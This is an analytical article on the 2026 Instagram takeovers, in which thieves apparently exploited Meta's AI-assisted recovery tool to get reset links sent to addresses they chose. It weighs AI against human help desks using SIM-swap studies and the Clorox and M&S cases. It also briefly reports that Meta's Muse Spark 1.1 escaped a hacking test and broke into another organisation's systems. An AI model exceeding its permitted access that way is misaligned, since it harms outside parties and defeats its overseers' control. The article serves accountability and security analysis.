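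Based on these dates, owners waited between 12 and 19 days after the discovery for a full explanation. That is not slow for a data breach, and Maine generally gives companies 30 days. But the states had an explanation at least a week before users did, and Meta could have included the same few sentences in its first emails.

Maine's listing also records that Meta offered no identity theft protection. This omission is less serious than it sounds because such services mainly watch for someone opening credit in another person's name, and Meta's list of exposed information does not include social security or bank card numbers. But direct messages can contain almost anything, including a photograph of a passport. Meta promised notices only to "potentially impacted users", which apparently excludes people who had sent those users messages.

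### "Disabled" and "leave all products on"

Meta told Nebraska that it had "disabled the AI-assisted support tool". According to internal documents Isaac and Tan saw, staff agreed to "leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, IG Forgot Password Chat.

Both statements can be true. If the exploited tool was that experiment, as Android Authority assumes, Meta could have turned it off completely while leaving its other products running. Pausing also fits the letter, in which Meta said it planned to relaunch the tool after fixing it.

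The statements would conflict if HTS, the exploited tool, was also available through another entry point. The staff had agreed to keep "all other entrypoints" open, so part of the tool would then have kept running after Meta told a state that it was off. Nothing public suggests that this happened.

Even if accurate, the letter is easy to misread. this week in security reported that Meta had "disabled the AI chatbot for now", which suggests that Meta turned off the whole assistant. Meta also did not tell Nebraska that the tool was an experiment, if it was one. A regulator might well want to know that a company had tested a new way of getting into accounts on real users' accounts. The word "experiment" does not mean that the tool was unfinished, because technology companies use it for almost any feature they offer to some users before others.

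Whether Meta was right to leave everything else on depends on whether the other entry points had the same fault. Meta had apparently not finished checking when it wrote to Nebraska, since it was still reviewing similar recovery processes. Turning off all AI support would also have left many people who had just lost accounts without help, because they could not find a human to give it. A reasonable compromise would have been to test each entry point with a wrong email address and leave on only those that rejected it. Meta may have done this, but it has not said so.

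### Layoffs and AI spending

The takeovers became public soon after large job cuts at Meta. Android Authority, citing the New York Times, reports that the company laid off more than 8,000 employees and moved another 7,000 to AI projects. It also repeats unconfirmed reports that Instagram's Trust and Safety division, which deals with abuse on the platform, shrank by 60%. HWSW gives a figure of 45% for Instagram's security team, which may be a different group.

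Isaac and Tan report that Meta cut jobs to offset its AI spending, pushed AI tools on its employees, and began a program to track their computer activity for AI training. The Swedish news site Dagens PS, citing Fast Company, reports in *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton* that Meta released three versions of its Muse Spark model in under four months while it cut 8,000 jobs.

No source shows that the cuts contributed to the bug. According to this week in security, it is not yet clear what led to the abuse of the chatbot, only that the incident came soon after the layoffs. Gergely Orosz's unnamed sources at Meta blame the cuts, but the layoffs came too late to have caused the bug.

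The cuts could more easily have affected the response, because Meta was losing staff while thousands of people needed their accounts back, but this is also a guess.

*Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed against Meta over hacked Facebook accounts, alleges that the company "decimated" its customer support team through layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 and did nothing for users who had lost access. If this is true, the shortage of human help began well before Meta launched the AI assistant.

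### Legal consequences and the relaunch

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of arrests, or of an inquiry into the takeovers by a state attorney general, the Federal Trade Commission, Congress or Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The Irish commission oversees Meta's use of personal data in the European Union, where companies normally have 72 hours to report a serious breach. If some of the victims lived there, Meta probably had to report the takeovers in Ireland too. Regulators do not usually publish such reports, so Meta may have reported the takeovers without the public knowing.

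No lawsuit over the takeovers is publicly known, though ClassActionU, a site that recruits clients for class actions, has invited affected users to come forward.

The 2024 Facebook suit suggests that such a case could be difficult. According to the legal news service Law360 (2024), which tracks what appears to be the same suit, a federal judge in California dismissed it in January 2026 because the users had not shown a viable claim for breach of contract, but allowed them to try again. Instagram users could make a more specific complaint than poor support, since Meta has admitted that its system sent reset links to the wrong people. They might still struggle to prove what they lost, particularly if they quickly got their accounts back.

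On 7 August, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about a separate incident, in which Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a test of its hacking ability and broke into another organisation's systems. She asked for a time-stamped timeline, an explanation of how Meta detected the problem, and confirmation that staff had followed the company's approval procedures. She did not mention the Instagram takeovers, but the same information about them would be just as useful.

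Meta has not announced a relaunch of HTS or published the results of its promised review. Dagens PS reported in September or later that Meta planned to bring its account recovery help to more countries. Meta had already announced that plan in March, before the takeovers, so the report is weak evidence that the tool is back.

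## Should an AI handle account recovery at all?

Meta told Nebraska that it would relaunch its AI recovery tool after fixing the address check. Some critics object to letting any chatbot decide who gets into an account. The main argument for it is that most Instagram users have otherwise had slow human support or none.

### The case for AI support

Human help at Meta was scarce before the assistant existed. In December 2025, Engadget's *Meta says it's fixing its broken support system* described a paid Meta Verified subscription as the most reliable way to reach live support. Even with a subscription, many users reported that the chat service could not help with more complex problems.

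An owner who never gets back into an account has lost it, just as if a thief had kept it. An AI tool can answer that owner immediately, and it can't take bribes, as some phone company employees have.

Instagram's scale is a good reason to automate routine recovery requests, but a weaker reason to leave users with nobody to turn to when automation fails. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* (2026) puts Instagram at roughly 3 billion active accounts and Meta at 70,000 employees. If we guess that 1% of accounts need help in a year and that each case takes a person 20 minutes, the work comes to 10 million hours, or about 5,500 full-time staff. That is a lot of people, but not an impossible number for a company of Meta's size, and it would need far fewer if software handled the easy cases.

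### Meta's 30% figure

Meta has offered only one number for the benefits of AI in account recovery. In a post on 4 December 2025, it wrote, "We've increased the relative success rate of hacked account recovery by more than 30%," referring to the United States and Canada that year.

By June 2026 the claim had changed. Meta said, according to Isaac and Tan, that the number of users who recovered hacked accounts in the two countries rose by 30% last year because of its automated "agents". Isaac and Tan were paraphrasing, so the new wording may be theirs and not Meta's.

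The December post attributed the 30% to a broader set of changes to account recovery, and the support assistant was still in testing at the time. The figure is therefore little evidence about the assistant, and no evidence about the tool that attackers exploited on Instagram the following spring.

A higher success rate also doesn't mean that more users recovered their accounts. In the same post, Meta said that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide. If hacks in the United States and Canada fell by 30% while the success rate rose by 30%, the number of people recovering an account would fall by 9% (0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91). The June version could still be true if hacks fell less in North America, or if a larger share of victims tried to recover their accounts. But it does not follow from the December version, which is safer to quote.

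Even the original figure is hard to judge because Meta did not give the starting rate. A rise from 10% to 13% and a rise from 60% to 78% are both relative increases of 30%, but among 1,000 hacked users, the first would help 30 more people and the second would help 180 more.

Meta also didn't give the number of wrongful recoveries, in which the service hands an account to someone who doesn't own it. If Meta counts every completed recovery as a success, wrongful recoveries improve the figure. The 2026 takeovers came too late to affect the 2025 number, but they would have counted as successes under that method.

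Meta also had no comparison group of users who kept the old process. It changed several things in the same year, so nobody can tell which change helped or whether the rate would have risen anyway.

In March 2026, Meta said that most people who had given feedback on the assistant reported a positive experience. That leaves out everyone who gave no feedback. It also doesn't show whether the assistant was helping the account's owner, since a thief who received a reset link would presumably have been satisfied too.

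### The case against it

404 Media wrote that the takeovers showed the "extreme risk" of handing support or critical functions to an AI chatbot. At Techdirt, Karl Bode blamed the takeovers on technology companies being in such a rush to justify their AI spending that they have forgotten basic testing and quality control.

Bode criticizes how Meta built this tool, and better testing would address that criticism. 404 Media's criticism goes further, but the takeovers only partly support it, because Meta says the failure was in ordinary code.

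I think the better objection is about what happens after something breaks.

When a program handles account recovery, anyone who finds a flaw in it can exploit it at any hour, and no employee is there to notice the same odd request being repeated. Having to talk to people slows thieves down. At ten minutes a call, 20,000 takeovers would take more than 3,300 hours on the phone, and a help desk employee might eventually report the calls to a supervisor. At Instagram, 44 days passed before Meta found the flaw.

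This objection applies to any automated system, including the ordinary "Forgot password" form, which few people want to abolish. Automation also has an advantage, since Meta could close the tool to everyone in a day, whereas a company whose staff habitually skip a check has to retrain all of them.

### How human help desks have done

Ian Goldin compares the chatbot to support staff whom thieves persuade to help them, and there is good evidence for the comparison. The best is a Princeton University study, *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), which tested how five US phone carriers checked callers who wanted to move a phone number to a new SIM card. A thief who moves someone's number this way receives the owner's calls and text messages, including login codes. At 17 of the websites the researchers examined, that alone was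 enough to take over an account.

Lee and colleagues invented ten identities and opened a prepaid account for each one at every carrier, 50 accounts in all. They used each account for at least a week to build a history. Between May and July 2019, research assistants phoned customer service, said that the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to switch to a new one. To simulate a thief, they relied only on the customer's name and phone number. When they couldn't answer a security question, they gave a wrong answer or claimed to have forgotten, but they used no other persuasion tactics.

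They succeeded 39 times out of 50.

| Carrier | Successes in 10 attempts | What the carrier accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Recent payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), recent payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing (3) |

In 30 of the 39 cases, the staff asked for proof and the caller supplied it. But a stranger could arrange for a payment or a call to appear on somebody else's account. The staff were consistently following a bad policy, so a human help desk can also have a single flaw that anyone who finds it can exploit.

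In the other nine cases, employees made the change although the caller had never passed a check. Lee and colleagues concluded that the carriers' back-end systems "do not enforce authentication requirements before a customer's account can be changed". Meta described a very similar problem at Instagram. Some employees were also too helpful. One at AT&T let a caller keep guessing a date and indicated whether the guesses were getting closer.

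The study was limited to prepaid accounts and ten attempts per carrier, and the researchers found tentative signs that carriers checked customers with monthly contracts more strictly. However, a real thief could have learned more about the victim and tried harder.

T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records as proof of identity. In 2023, the US communications regulator, the FCC, ordered carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any request, but it delayed several parts of the rules indefinitely. According to the law firm Nelson Mullins, the White House budget office approved the revised rules in January 2025, and they were to take effect once the FCC published a notice.

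In 50 test calls about prepaid accounts, Lee and colleagues found that four out of five SIM swap attempts succeeded. The FCC's acting chair, whom they quote on their website, overstated this by saying their study found that rate for SIM swap attempts across the United States.

### Clorox and Marks & Spencer

Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over a 2023 cyberattack. Cognizant ran the service desk that reset passwords for Clorox employees. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes Clorox's claim that Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy". Clorox alleges that the attacker got login details by phoning and asking for them.

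Clorox's lawsuit against Cognizant includes three partial call transcripts in which support staff allegedly reset passwords without asking for an employee number or a manager's name, according to Carrier Management (2025). SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack* reports that Clorox wants $380 million, including $49 million for repairing the damage, with most of the rest for lost business.

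Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. In a longer press statement, which Cyber Daily quotes, Cognizant called Clorox's own security system "inept".

TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach* lists Clorox's legal claims as breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a California judge threw out the misrepresentation claim in March 2026 but let most of the case continue. The ruling does not establish that Clorox's account of the calls is true.

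The April 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) is weaker evidence about help desks, although people often cite it. Archie Norman, the company's chairman, told members of parliament in the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person with that person's details. He also said a third party was involved. M&S estimated the lost profit at £300 million before insurance.

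Norman said that the attackers "didn't just rock up" and ask for a password change, and he did not say that a help desk had reset a password. Suspicion fell on Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), which ran the M&S service desk. TCS denied that attackers had compromised any of its systems or users, according to National Technology News' *TCS denies system breach in Marks & Spencer cyber attack*. Computer Weekly describes talk linking the company to other attacks as unconfirmed speculation. M&S later ended the service desk contract, but TCS said that this and the attack were "clearly unrelated", according to TechRadar's *M&S drops TCS IT service desk contract*.

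Norman also told the committee that 50,000 people worked on the company's systems and that an attacker "has only to be lucky once". Similarly, a thief who targets employees needs to find only one who is careless.

### What the comparison can show

These cases show that a person would not necessarily have stopped the Instagram thieves. If the bug worked as Meta describes, nearly everyone who asked for a reset link to the wrong address got one. Callers to AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon also succeeded in all 30 of their attempts.

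These cases can't show whether people or AI tools make more mistakes overall. The Clorox and M&S attacks became famous because the damage was enormous, and nobody outside those companies knows how many impostors their help desks turned away. Lee and colleagues counted the carriers' failures, but all their calls were simulated attacks, so the study doesn't show how often carriers refuse honest customers. For Instagram, there is a maximum number of takeovers but no public total of the requests the tool handled.

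The kind of harm also differs. An attacker who fools a corporate help desk may shut down one large company. The Instagram flaw let thieves into up to 20,225 accounts, many of which would hardly have been worth a long phone call to steal. Automated recovery can take so little effort that ordinary people's accounts become worth stealing, which is a drawback of automation even if each decision is no worse than a person's.

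### What the US identity standard requires

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), in the volume numbered SP 800-63B-4, recognise four general ways to recover an account:

- a saved recovery code, which the owner received earlier and stored somewhere safe
- an issued recovery code, which the service sends to one of the owner's recovery addresses
- a code sent to a recovery contact, a trusted person whom the owner named in advance
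- repeated identity proofing, in which the owner goes through the original identity check again

If the owner never proved their identity when opening the account, as is normal on Instagram, the service must ask for one of the three kinds of code. If the account has two-factor authentication, the owner must provide two codes obtained by different methods, provide one code plus a remaining proof such as the password, or repeat the original identity check if there was one.

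A code sent by text message must expire within ten minutes, and one sent by email within 24 hours. The service must limit the number of wrong guesses, and the notice it sends after a recovery must explain what to do if someone else requested it.

The NIST standard lets a claimant, someone who has not yet proved that they own the account, choose which of the account's recovery addresses receives an issued code. The claimant can't type in a new address. The standard's phrase "claimant-chosen address" could seem to permit what happened at Instagram, but the sentence before it refers to recovery addresses that the subscriber, meaning the account holder, maintains.

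The check Meta says it intended would have met that central requirement, but the broken version did not. For accounts with two-factor authentication, Instagram required a code at login, which served roughly the same purpose as the extra proof in the standard.

NIST wrote these rules for US government information systems, so they do not bind Meta. They allow for contact with a service's agent during recovery without specifying whether the agent is a person or a program, so they don't rule out AI. They also require a code, which suggests that either kind of agent may guide the owner through recovery but may not waive that requirement.

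Because of that strictness, someone who has lost every registered address, saved no code, named no contact and never proved their identity cannot recover their account through the standard methods. Instagram's optional selfie video may help some of these people, but it is not quite repeated identity proofing if the service never checked who they were in the first place.

### The figures that would decide it

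The rates of wrongful recoveries and wrongful refusals per thousand requests would do the most to settle whether an AI should handle account recovery. Meta would need to publish both rates for AI support, human support, the ordinary web form and any combination of these that it uses.

Either rate is easy to improve by letting the other get worse. A help desk that nobody can reach gives no accounts to thieves, but it also leaves owners locked out. An owner who gives up after six hours in a queue should therefore count as a wrongful refusal, even if no employee rejected the request.

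Suppose, for illustration, that for every thousand requests an AI tool gives two accounts to the wrong person and refuses 100 rightful owners, while human staff give away one account and refuse 250 owners. Switching to human staff would prevent one theft for every 150 additional owners locked out. Some people would accept that for the account of a government official or a business, but not for an account somebody uses to look at friends' photographs. Meta might therefore reasonably use different kinds of support for different accounts.

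The raw rates could still mislead, because thieves go wherever recovery is easiest. For example, thieves might make 50 of every thousand requests to human staff but only five of every thousand to the AI tool. If each lets in one thief in five, the staff will make ten wrongful recoveries per thousand requests and the tool one, even though they are equally good at stopping thieves. To avoid this, Meta could assign similar requests at random to different kinds of support. It could also hire testers to attack each kind in the same way, as Lee and colleagues did with the carriers.

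Wrongful refusals are harder to count than wrongful recoveries, because an owner whose account is stolen usually complains, while one who is locked out may just open a new account. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, Meta would have to investigate a random sample of refused requests thoroughly enough to find out who made each one.

An average over a quiet year would also not show the risk of a single fault affecting many accounts. The exploited tool might have had an excellent record on 16 April. Alongside the two rates, Meta would need to report the largest number of accounts exposed by any one fault, and how long faults went undetected under each kind of support.
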